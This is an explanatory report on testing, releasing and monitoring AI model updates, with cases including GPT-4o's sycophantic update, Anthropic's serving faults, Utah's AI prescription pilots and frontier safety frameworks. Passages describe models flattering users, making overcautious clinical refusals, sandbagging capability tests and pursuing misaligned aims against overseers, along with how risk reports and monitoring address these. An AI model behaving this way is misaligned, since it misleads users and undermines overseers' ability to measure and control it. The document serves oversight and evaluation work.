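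In the example, the seller finishes with 1.2^35 × 0.8^25, or about $2.20. If the new version kept winning disagreements at the same rate, the total would reach $20 after about 225 of them, or roughly 1,900 cases. The 1,900 isn't directly comparable with the earlier 2,350, because the bet tests only for improvement. To test for harm, the seller would run a second bet on the old version.

The multipliers 1.2 and 0.8 are also the probabilities 60% and 40% divided by 50%. With this stake, the bet is a version of Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s, without his lower limit for stopping when the evidence is too weak. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains the equivalence. Kotawala found that the freedom to stop at any time roughly doubled the threshold for evidence in the leaderboard comparisons.

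### When the judge changes

Many companies use a model to grade an AI assistant's answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. But the grading model makes mistakes and its developer may update it, so the assistant's score can change even if the assistant hasn't.

Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time. The old judge accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so the assistant scores 87.5%. With a more lenient judge that accepts 97% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, the same answers score 90.8%. Changing the judge raises the score by 3.3 points, which is more than the difference between the two versions in the example.

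In October, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured what happens to a judge's accuracy after an upgrade. Their judges rated how relevant a passage of text was to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. The queries and human ratings came from two public collections, TREC Deep Learning 2019 and 2020. The researchers kept the instructions fixed and replaced only the model, using successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. These are some of the results with the simpler of two sets of instructions:

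| Change of judge | Exact agreement with people, 2019 | Exact agreement, 2020 | Ratings that went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 60.3% to 38.7% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23.0% to 35.9% | 23.8% to 40.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini Flash Lite 3.1 to 3.5 | 46.8% to 54.1% | 58.8% to 62.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3.7 to 3.8 | 45.0% to 46.7% | 51.6% to 51.2% | 2.3% |

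The paper describes the last column as a share of the older model's correct ratings, but the figures fit only as a share of all ratings. GPT-4o mini was right on about 58%, and losing 28% of those would lower its agreement by only 16 points, but agreement fell by more than 20. The GPT upgrade therefore lost nearly half of the older model's correct ratings, and the Llama upgrade lost over a quarter, even though Llama's overall agreement improved greatly.

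The effect also depended on the instructions. With the second set, which had the judge answer a list of questions about each passage, the same GPT upgrade raised the judge's agreement with people in both collections.

Chance can't explain the large changes. When Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash judges three times, overall agreement varied by less than 0.1 points. Individual ratings may still have changed in both directions, as Opus 5's verdicts did, so a little of the 2.3% could be noise. The study covers one kind of judging, but it is good evidence that a new judge needs checking even if it comes from the same family as the old one.

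### Checking the judge against people

The first precaution is to have the same version of the judge mark the answers from both versions of the assistant. If the judge has changed, the new judge should mark the saved answers again.

The seller can also correct for the judge's mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having both people and the judge mark a set of answers to estimate two rates: q₁, the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and q₀, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share s of all answers, the corrected accuracy is:

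accuracy = (s + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

For the old judge above, this gives (0.875 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.8 − 1), or 90%. The two rates are themselves estimates with margins of error, so the corrected score is less certain than it looks. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) finds that this uncertainty noticeably weakens tests of whether a failure rate is below a safety limit.

The judge's error rates may also differ between versions of the assistant. If the new version writes more convincing wrong answers and the judge accepts 40% of them instead of 20%, the new version will appear two points better even though they are equally accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using one correction for both models without justification, especially when they are nearly tied. People should mark some answers from each version so that each can be corrected separately.

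To detect changes in the judge over time, Li proposes having the current judge regularly re-mark a fixed set of answers that humans have also marked. The answers never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. In one experiment, Li gave the judge stricter instructions and kept checking 200 answers. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the product in the other ten. In another experiment, with only 50 answers checked a quarter as often, it usually attributed a change in the judge to the product.

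Human marks are expensive, but the seller may not need many. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, points out that if two versions give the same answer to a case, both are right or both are wrong, so people need to mark only the cases where the answers differ. If the answers match in 99% of cases, accuracy can't have changed by more than one percentage point, whatever the right answers are. This works for yes-or-no refund decisions but not for free text, where two good replies rarely match word for word.

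*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) shows that, among the cases that do need marking, concentrating human checks on those where the judge is unsure can backfire. In one simulation, a rule that did this needed 1,426 human marks with a judge that was 93.3% accurate and 2,743 with one that was 99.9% accurate. If people rarely check the confident cases, each one they do check has to stand for many others. A single unexpected result could then overturn the estimate, so the sequential test has to bet very cautiously. The paper's own method checks confident cases more often where a mistake would matter most, and it needed 518 marks with the more accurate judge.

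### Adopt, reject or collect more evidence

A company might adopt any version that its test doesn't show to be worse, but a poor test makes this rule easier to pass. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) consider a version that is 20 points worse, when the company can tolerate a loss of five and the standard error is ten. The company's "no detected harm" rule would release this version 56% of the time, while a rule requiring evidence that the loss is within the tolerance would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

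The seller should therefore choose the largest loss it can accept for each group of cases before it sees any results. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the change in each group:

| Decision | When to make it |
|---|---|
| Adopt | In every group, the whole interval is better than the largest acceptable loss, and the new version has made no disqualifying mistake |
| Reject | In any group, the whole interval is worse than the largest acceptable loss, or the new version has made a disqualifying mistake |
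| Collect more evidence | Anything else; keep the old version in the meantime |

In the example, the interval runs from −1 to +5 points. If the seller can accept a loss of two points, the overall result supports adoption, even though the gain could be due to chance. If the seller can accept a loss of only half a point, it needs more cases.

Results for one group of cases could change the decision. Suppose 50 of the 500 cases concern damaged appliances, and the new version got nine of these wrong that the old version got right, while correcting only one of the old version's errors. The interval for that group runs from about −28 to −4 points, so the new version fails on that group. The seller can reject the version or leave those questions to staff. If the seller noticed the pattern only while reading the failures, it should confirm it on new cases, because failures will usually cluster somewhere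 by chance.

This rule is hard to meet for small groups. Even if the new version loses none of 40 cases, the true loss could be as high as 7%, so the seller needs about 150 cases to establish a two-point limit. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem in their handwritten-digit recognition experiments, where the rule kept the old model every time because there was too little data. The seller can accept a wider margin where mistakes do little harm, such as delivery questions, and focus its effort on cases where they do more.

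Collecting more evidence means adding new cases, not repeating the test until the version passes. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a company tested 100 harmful versions on the same cases and released any that passed. It released a harmful version 97.5% of the time when it didn't correct for the number of attempts. If the seller repairs its assistant after a failed test, it should use the old cases to guide the repair and new ones to decide whether to adopt the repaired version.

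## Releasing changes in stages and monitoring them in use

Suppose the repaired version of the appliance seller's assistant passes the new test cases. If the seller released it to every customer at once, any fault the tests missed would reach all of them. In a staged release, the seller uses the new version for a small amount of real work, checks the results, and then uses it for more.

### From an unseen run to every customer

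The release begins with a shadow run, in which the new version receives a copy of each customer's message but customers see only the old version's replies. Staff compare the two versions' replies. Because the messages are real, they may include questions that nobody thought to put in the tests.

During a shadow run, the new version works on the copy of the order system. The run tests only one reply at a time because the customer is responding to what the old version wrote, so the seller can't see how a whole conversation with the new version would have gone.

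To find that out, the seller has to give the new version to some customers, a group engineers call a canary. The seller should choose these customers at random and keep each of them on one version, so that nobody's assistant changes halfway through a problem. It should compare them with customers using the old version in the same week, so that an outside event such as a delivery strike affects both groups.

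| Stage | What the seller measures | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Replies and actions that differ from the old version's, delay, cost | The contractor |
| 10% of customers | Complaints, cases passed to staff, discounts, cancelled orders | The contractor and anyone who reads the conversations |
| 50% of customers | The same counts, compared between the two groups | The same people, and a program that switches back if a count passes its limit |
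| Everyone | The same counts, compared with earlier weeks | The same people and program, with someone on call at night |

Anyone listed in the last column can stop the release if they suspect a problem, because stopping it by mistake only keeps the old version in use for a few more days. Only the person accountable for the assistant should be able to widen the release, and only after looking at the results.

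Releasing a change to a small group first protects customers but makes faults harder to see. If the seller has 2,000 conversations a month, a tenth of its customers produce about 46 a week. A fault that affects one conversation in 100 has a 37% chance of appearing in that week. With half of the customers, the chance is 90%. A small company therefore has to hold each stage until it has seen enough conversations, which for a one-in-100 fault is about 300, as in the privacy tests. That takes nine days with half of the customers and six and a half weeks with a tenth.

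The seller also needs a way to switch back to the old version. It should rehearse and time the switch, because the developer may have retired the old version, or that version may not be able to continue a conversation that the new one started. Switching back doesn't undo what the new version did, so the seller needs a list of every order the new version cancelled. Staff can then restore any that were cancelled by mistake before the warehouse sells the goods to someone else.

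### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, a pattern that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

OpenAI had tested the model on mathematics, coding and conversation. Its safety tests focused on harm that malicious users might cause. Experts had spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users had tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups. That test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and patterns of use. The results were generally good. Some of the experts said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users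 who tried it liked it.

None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The A/B test was misleading because people often like being flattered, and testing more users would probably have given the same wrong result with more statistical confidence. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training, so the training and the test probably shared this bias. The company thinks the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

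Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour went against the company's published specification for its models. OpenAI had no test that could block a release for breaking this requirement.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's hidden instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began returning all users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company had to avoid causing new faults.

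If OpenAI had kept the update to 5% of its users until Sunday, most people would never have seen it. But fewer people would have reported the problem, so OpenAI might have taken longer to notice it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even 5% would have been 25 million people.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence against it is a tester's judgement. It planned an optional trial phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates. The appliance seller could adopt a modest version of the rule about testers. If someone reading conversations feels uneasy about the new version, the seller would delay the release by a day while a colleague reads 50 more.

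### Three faults without a new model

A model's answers can also get worse when its developer hasn't changed the model. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude degraded some of its answers, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* recounts:

| Fault | Effect | Began | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers meant for much longer texts | 5 August | From 4 September |
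| Wrong setting on some servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| Bug in a compiler, which translates code for the chips | Claude sometimes lost the most likely next word | 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Before a change goes out, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers also try the change by hand and release it to small canary groups. These checks missed all three faults. Benchmark scores didn't reliably differ between a working system and a broken one, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

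The routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Suppose that 5% of answers are normally bad and that the error doubled that rate for the requests it affected. The overall rate would rise from 5% to 5.04%, and a test would need about 4.7 million answers from each group to detect the difference four times out of five. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests. The overall rate would have been 5.8%, and about 12,500 answers from each group would have been enough.

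The fault spread because of a change on 29 August to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers. Complaints jumped that day, but nobody immediately connected them with such an ordinary change. The appliance seller can make such connections easier to spot by keeping one dated list of every change, including those that seem unrelated to the assistant.

Averages over all requests also understated the problem. Anthropic's system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A company that counts affected users as well as messages may notice this kind of fault sooner.

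In December 2024, engineers wrote a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler. Removing a workaround should therefore go through the same stages as any other change.

Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters and built evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also decided to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers. This last change is probably the most useful, because a test on a separate copy of the model couldn't have found requests going to the wrong servers. Outsiders can't check either company's account of the causes, though both describe mistakes they had little reason to invent.

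### Giving an AI more authority

The seller can give the assistant more authority in the same gradual way. For refunds, the assistant might begin by proposing decisions for staff to approve. Later it could decide on small refunds itself, with staff checking each decision afterwards, and eventually staff might check only a sample.

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and after that checks a weekly sample.

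Nolla can't loosen these rules alone, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all the parties, including two state agencies, to sign any change to the company's safety plan. The pilot runs for 12 months under the agreement, and Nolla's terms of service can't exclude its liability for medical harm.

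The number of patients limits what physicians can learn from each stage. If they find no mistakes in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they find none in 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. Physicians may also be slow to notice from the weekly sample that the system has got worse. If they checked 20 prescriptions a week (an invented figure) and 2% of prescriptions were wrong, they would take three weeks on average to find a wrong one.

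In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine* explains that physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Physicians were still reviewing the AI's work seven months after the launch, which Fortune (2026) had reported as "no doctor required".

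Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

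The 97% figure is too high because the second physician saw only cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the figure but never lower it. Slides from the State of Utah give a fairer comparison, in which clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. However, all the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

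The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected to the whole idea, arguing that a clinician needs to reassess the dose, side effects and possible interactions at every refill. Otherwise, it argued, some patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The agreement rates don't fully resolve this objection, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, the physician might not have known about it. Following the patients for several months and comparing them with patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs would provide much better evidence.

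The board called for the pilot's suspension in April. The state instead continued it with changes, such as removing one drug from the list and clarifying who is liable, and set up a joint working group with the board. Authority can therefore also be reduced in stages.

Physicians also judged 31% of the AI's clinical refusals overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can tune the system to approve more. The overly cautious refusals make up at most about 9% of all cases, but if the AI approved them, roughly one renewal in nine would be of a kind it previously refused. Results from the cautious system can't justify giving the tuned system more freedom, so physicians should approve those renewals in advance until they have reviewed enough of them.

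The seller's refund decisions are a simpler case, because most mistakes cost only money. Suppose staff review 500 proposed decisions and correct five. The true error rate is then probably between 0.3% and 2.3%. With 300 refunds a month and an average loss of $80 per mistake, even the higher rate would cost about $560 a month, whereas checking every decision for five minutes would take staff 25 hours a month. The seller could reasonably let the assistant decide small refunds, and it should write down the conditions for withdrawing that permission, such as three wrong refunds in a week.

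That reasoning depends on staff checking the 500 decisions carefully. People who have approved hundreds of good proposals may stop reading them closely. The seller can add a few proposals it knows are wrong and see how many of them staff catch.

People can also give an AI system more authority without weighing the evidence, as the contractor did by letting the assistant cancel orders. Experience may justify the growing trust that OpenAI's researchers place in their agents, but people tend to remember the tasks that went well. A record of successes and failures for each kind of task is a better basis for deciding whether to extend an agent's authority.

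### What to monitor, and what gets in the way

Monitoring has to continue after the last stage of release, and for some systems the law requires it. Nobody knows how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, includes this question in NIST's list of open problems.

NIST's main work on monitoring is the 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, also known as NIST AI 800-4. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by more than 200 people from government, companies and universities, and reviewed 87 papers. From these they drew six categories of monitoring. The measures in the last column are examples for the appliance seller:

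| Category | Question | One measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of 50 sampled replies a week that state the returns policy correctly |
| Operations | Is the service consistently available? | Share of messages that get a reply within ten seconds |
| Human factors | How well do people and the system work together? | Share of customers who write again within a week about the same problem |
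| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Number of replies that disclose another customer's details |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Share of new conversations that begin by telling the customer they are talking to an AI |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects on people? | Difference in error rates between customers who write fluent English and those who don't |

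The categories can help companies find gaps in their monitoring. Many would measure speed and accuracy but not whether customers had to write again. Human factors came up relatively more often in the workshops than in the papers, which may mean that researchers have neglected them. But Rao and colleagues mostly collected opinions, and much of the material is from 2025 or earlier. Their report is good evidence that practitioners meet certain obstacles, but it can't establish how common each one is or which kind of monitoring works best.

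Monitoring a system in use is difficult partly because the correct answers aren't known in advance, as they are in a test. They may arrive weeks later, cost money to establish, or never become known. The seller might learn that the assistant misjudged a refund only when the customer disputes it, so the seller needs staff to mark a small random sample every week. Asking customers to rate replies is cheaper, but one participant warned that most people ignore such surveys and that unhappy customers are more likely to respond.

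Logs can also be scattered across different systems. The developer has a record of the model's replies, the order system has the cancellations, and the phone system has the complaints. If each system records the same conversation number, staff can reconstruct what happened. Participants also pointed out that some employees use AI through personal accounts, which leaves the employer with no record.

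Suppliers may add features faster than their customers can work out how to monitor them. Suppliers can reduce this problem by keeping each new feature off until someone has chosen a measure for monitoring it.

The cost of monitoring is harder to avoid, especially when a person has to review an agent's long tasks. Participants also said that customers may not want to pay for monitoring and that companies have little reason to report their own incidents. At the appliance seller, the sales department wants long hours and few interruptions, so the person reading the conversations should report to someone outside that department.

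Even good monitoring achieves little if nobody knows how to respond to a warning. Participants said that organisations often had no clear plan for handling the anomalies they detected. For every measure in the table, the seller should set a level that triggers action and name the person who must act.

### Noticing drift

The seller can detect some drift without knowing whether a single reply is right. It can sort a sample of each month's conversations by topic and compare the mix with January's:

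distance = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of conversations about topic i in January, and qᵢ is the share now. Suppose deliveries have fallen from 58% to 45% and returns from 30% to 27%, while damaged appliances have risen from 2% to 18% and everything else has stayed at 10%. The distance is half of 13 + 3 + 16, or 16 percentage points. This means 16% of January's conversations would have to change topic to match the current mix.

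Even if the mix hadn't changed, two samples of 200 conversations would differ by five or six points on average, so 16 points is probably a real shift. The method can miss a new topic if the sorting program has no category for it. In March, questions about cracked hobs might all have gone into "everything else", so someone should read a few conversations from that group each month.

The mix of topics can change without the assistant's answers getting worse. The fixed questions that the seller asks overnight help to find the cause. If the topics have shifted but the score on those questions is steady, the customers have probably changed. If the score has fallen but the topics are steady, the model or another part of the system has probably changed. If both are steady but more customers are writing again about the same problem, the cause may be an outdated policy document or a fault that the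 questions don't cover.

Simple counts can reveal changes in behaviour, provided the seller allows for chance. Suppose the assistant normally offers 12 discounts a week. If the offers are independent, the count will typically vary by three or four either way, and will reach 23 by chance only about once in six years. An alarm set at 23 would therefore rarely go off by chance, but it would take about seven weeks on average to detect a moderate change, such as a rise in the true rate to 18 a week.

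Adding up several weeks of data makes it possible to detect a smaller shift with few false alarms. Four normal weeks produce about 48 discounts, with a typical variation of seven, while four weeks at the higher rate produce about 72. A second alarm set at 69 for the four-week total would probably catch the change within about a month.

### Turning an incident into a test

Suppose a customer reports that the assistant has given her another customer's address. The seller first disconnects the assistant from customer records to prevent further harm. It then saves the conversation, the model version, the instructions, the documents the assistant read and the results it got from the order system. Without these, the seller may not be able to reproduce the failure.

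The contractor next tries to reproduce the fault on the copy of the order system. If the assistant fails one time in ten, the contractor needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Anthropic had difficulty reproducing its compiler bug because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Once the fault reappears, the contractor cuts the conversation down to the parts needed to trigger it and replaces the real people with invented ones. The test needs a rule for passing, such as "the reply contains no address except the customer's own". The contractor then runs the test on both the faulty assistant and the repaired one. If the faulty assistant passes every time, the test doesn't detect the original fault.

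A test of that exact wording would do little to protect the seller, since the next fraudster will phrase the request differently. The contractor should also test versions that ask for phone numbers or order histories, or that claim to come from a relative. All these tests then go into the regression suite and the release gate. Meanwhile, someone searches past conversations for other customers whose details the assistant disclosed.

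Developers learn from incidents in much the same way, and their new tests can also be too narrow. Anthropic's check for unexpected characters should catch the fault that put Thai into English answers if it recurs, but it wouldn't have caught the routing error. The continuous checks on live systems cover a wider range of faults, including some that nobody has seen yet.

The seller should also tell the developer about the incident, because other customers may be using the same model. It should find the right contact before an incident happens, because reporting can be difficult. One participant in NIST's workshops didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

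### Monitoring and privacy

Monitoring often means reading customers' messages, which may include their address or an account of an injury. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations with Claude, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. These limits protect users' privacy, but in August 2025 they also kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to find the faults. The company has said it will build tools for investigating users' reports while keeping that protection.

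Removing names may not be enough to keep users anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that an outsider could identify the user from the times and details of an agent's activities, which an incident report might record. But if a program deletes every address before staff read the conversations, nobody will notice that the assistant gave out the wrong one. The program can instead replace each detail with a consistent label, such as "address of customer B". Staff would then see that customer A had received B's address without learning where either of them lives.

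Privacy rules can still allow independent checks. Under Utah's agreement, Nolla may not sell patients' data, but it may share individual records with approved outside auditors after removing identifying information. The seller could similarly let only two trained readers open full conversations, record each time they do, and delete the sample after 90 days unless it contains an incident.

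## How frontier developers re-examine their own practice

The developer that supplies the appliance seller's model also has to keep checking its own judgements. Some concern far worse outcomes than a wrong refund, such as the model helping somebody make a biological weapon or working against the people who oversee it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a safety framework that explains how the company looks for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them.

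### From a dangerous capability to a safeguard

A safety framework begins with a kind of harm and the capability a model would need to cause it. The developer sets a threshold for that capability, tests its models against it, and decides which safeguards a model needs once it crosses the threshold. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets four thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such a model, Anthropic filters dangerous requests, limits who can get an exemption, rewards outsiders who find ways round the filters, and protects the model against theft. The other three thresholds cover new kinds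 of weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research.

A test can confirm a dangerous capability more easily than it can rule one out. A model that fails may have the capability but need better prompts or tools, or it may have detected the test and deliberately underperformed, so developers need a safety margin. In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that they were necessary.

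The margin also has to allow for capability growth before the next test. Suppose a developer measures capability by time horizon, tests every six months, and sets a warning level at half the threshold. If horizons double every seven months, they grow 1.8-fold between tests, so a test would show that models had passed the warning level before they reached the threshold. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow 3.2-fold, and models could pass both levels between tests.

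Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety. It doesn't specify which test results would put a model over a threshold, because it thinks AI is developing too quickly to do so in advance. This avoids tying the policy to a test that may soon be saturated, but outsiders can't tell beforehand what result would oblige the company to act.

### What triggers a new assessment

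The first frameworks tied testing to effective compute, which combines training compute with gains from better algorithms. In 2023, OpenAI planned new tests each time effective compute doubled, and Anthropic each time it grew fourfold. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. Under such rules, testing speeds up when training does. But better tools and prompts can also make a model more capable without any further training, and later frameworks rely on other triggers:

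| | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment | The calendar, a significantly more capable release, or a significantly riskier internal model | Regular tests of the strongest models, with a review before launch | A new frontier model, a much more capable agent, or a significant change in how people can use an existing model |
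| What the company publishes | A risk report every three to six months, and separate analyses of some models | A report with each major model | Its findings with each frontier model |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal safety councils | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| Outside review | Compulsory in some cases | Outside testing for some risks | Outside testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it |

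Google and OpenAI may have changed their policies since 2025.

Anthropic's schedule doesn't adjust to the pace of progress. If that pace has doubled, the longest permitted gap of six months now covers as much progress as a year used to. The other triggers partly make up for this. When Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. But the company itself judges what counts as "significantly" greater.

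A developer's definition of a frontier model can also exclude a model from safety reporting. Fortune reported that in 2025 OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", although the company advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o. Deployers often choose cheaper models like this one, so the model they use may have no safety report of its own.

Until February 2026, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

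The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that these are not hard commitments. The policy lists alignment, or making models behave as intended, among the subjects the roadmap will cover. But in November, Cheng (2026) noted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that the roadmap had no alignment goal.

### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Its policy allows two ways to meet it. The first is for the company's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it had sustained without such help over at least three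 generations of models. The second way also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that further acceleration seem likely if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' worth into one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice the rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. If training compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year.

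According to a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based the determination on its expectations for future models and the general pace of its progress, not on the behaviour of the models it already had. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in a document published with Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns only that model, while the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

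A threshold based on a test depends on what an existing model does, so anyone with access to the model can repeat the test and challenge the result. If the threshold is based on expectation instead, nobody can fully check the forecast behind it until the period it covers is over.

The forecast can still be the better basis for a decision. Benchmarks reveal faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and a trend across three generations of models takes even longer to appear. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic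 leaned towards thinking they had not. If stronger security takes a year to build, a company that waits until everyone agrees before starting will be without it for that year.

A company has more freedom in choosing a forecast than in reporting a test result. A company that wanted to avoid extra obligations could forecast slower progress. In its filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Publishing a figure and a date would let outsiders compare the forecast with what happens, and give the company a reason to revise its determination if the forecast proved wrong.

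Anthropic's policy now requires it to pursue ambitious security projects, keep records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search those records for threats from people and models. Anthropic must also systematically test how Claude behaves and publish its findings, subject to outside review. The policy's detailed minimum rules for outside review apply only when a particular model crosses the threshold and the public report leaves out important information. Since Anthropic based its determination on its overall progress rather than on a particular model, it isn't clear whether those rules apply yet.

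On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, and has tended to accept their conclusions but find the evidence inadequate. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion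 based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addressed misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developer didn't intend. The company had raised its rating of this risk from very low to low. It argued that its models were unlikely to be good at causing harm unnoticed, that serious hidden misalignment was unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if a model misbehaved.

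Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

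A simplified formula shows why a conclusion of this kind weakens as models improve:

risk = m × c × f

The risk of catastrophe is m × c × f, where m is the chance that a model has harmful aims, c is the chance that such a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and f is the chance that safeguards then fail to stop it. With invented values of 10%, 1% and 50%, the risk is 0.05%. If c rises to 40% with the next model, the risk becomes 2%, 40 times as high, even though training and safeguards are as good as before. In practice f would probably rise too, because a more capable model is harder to monitor.

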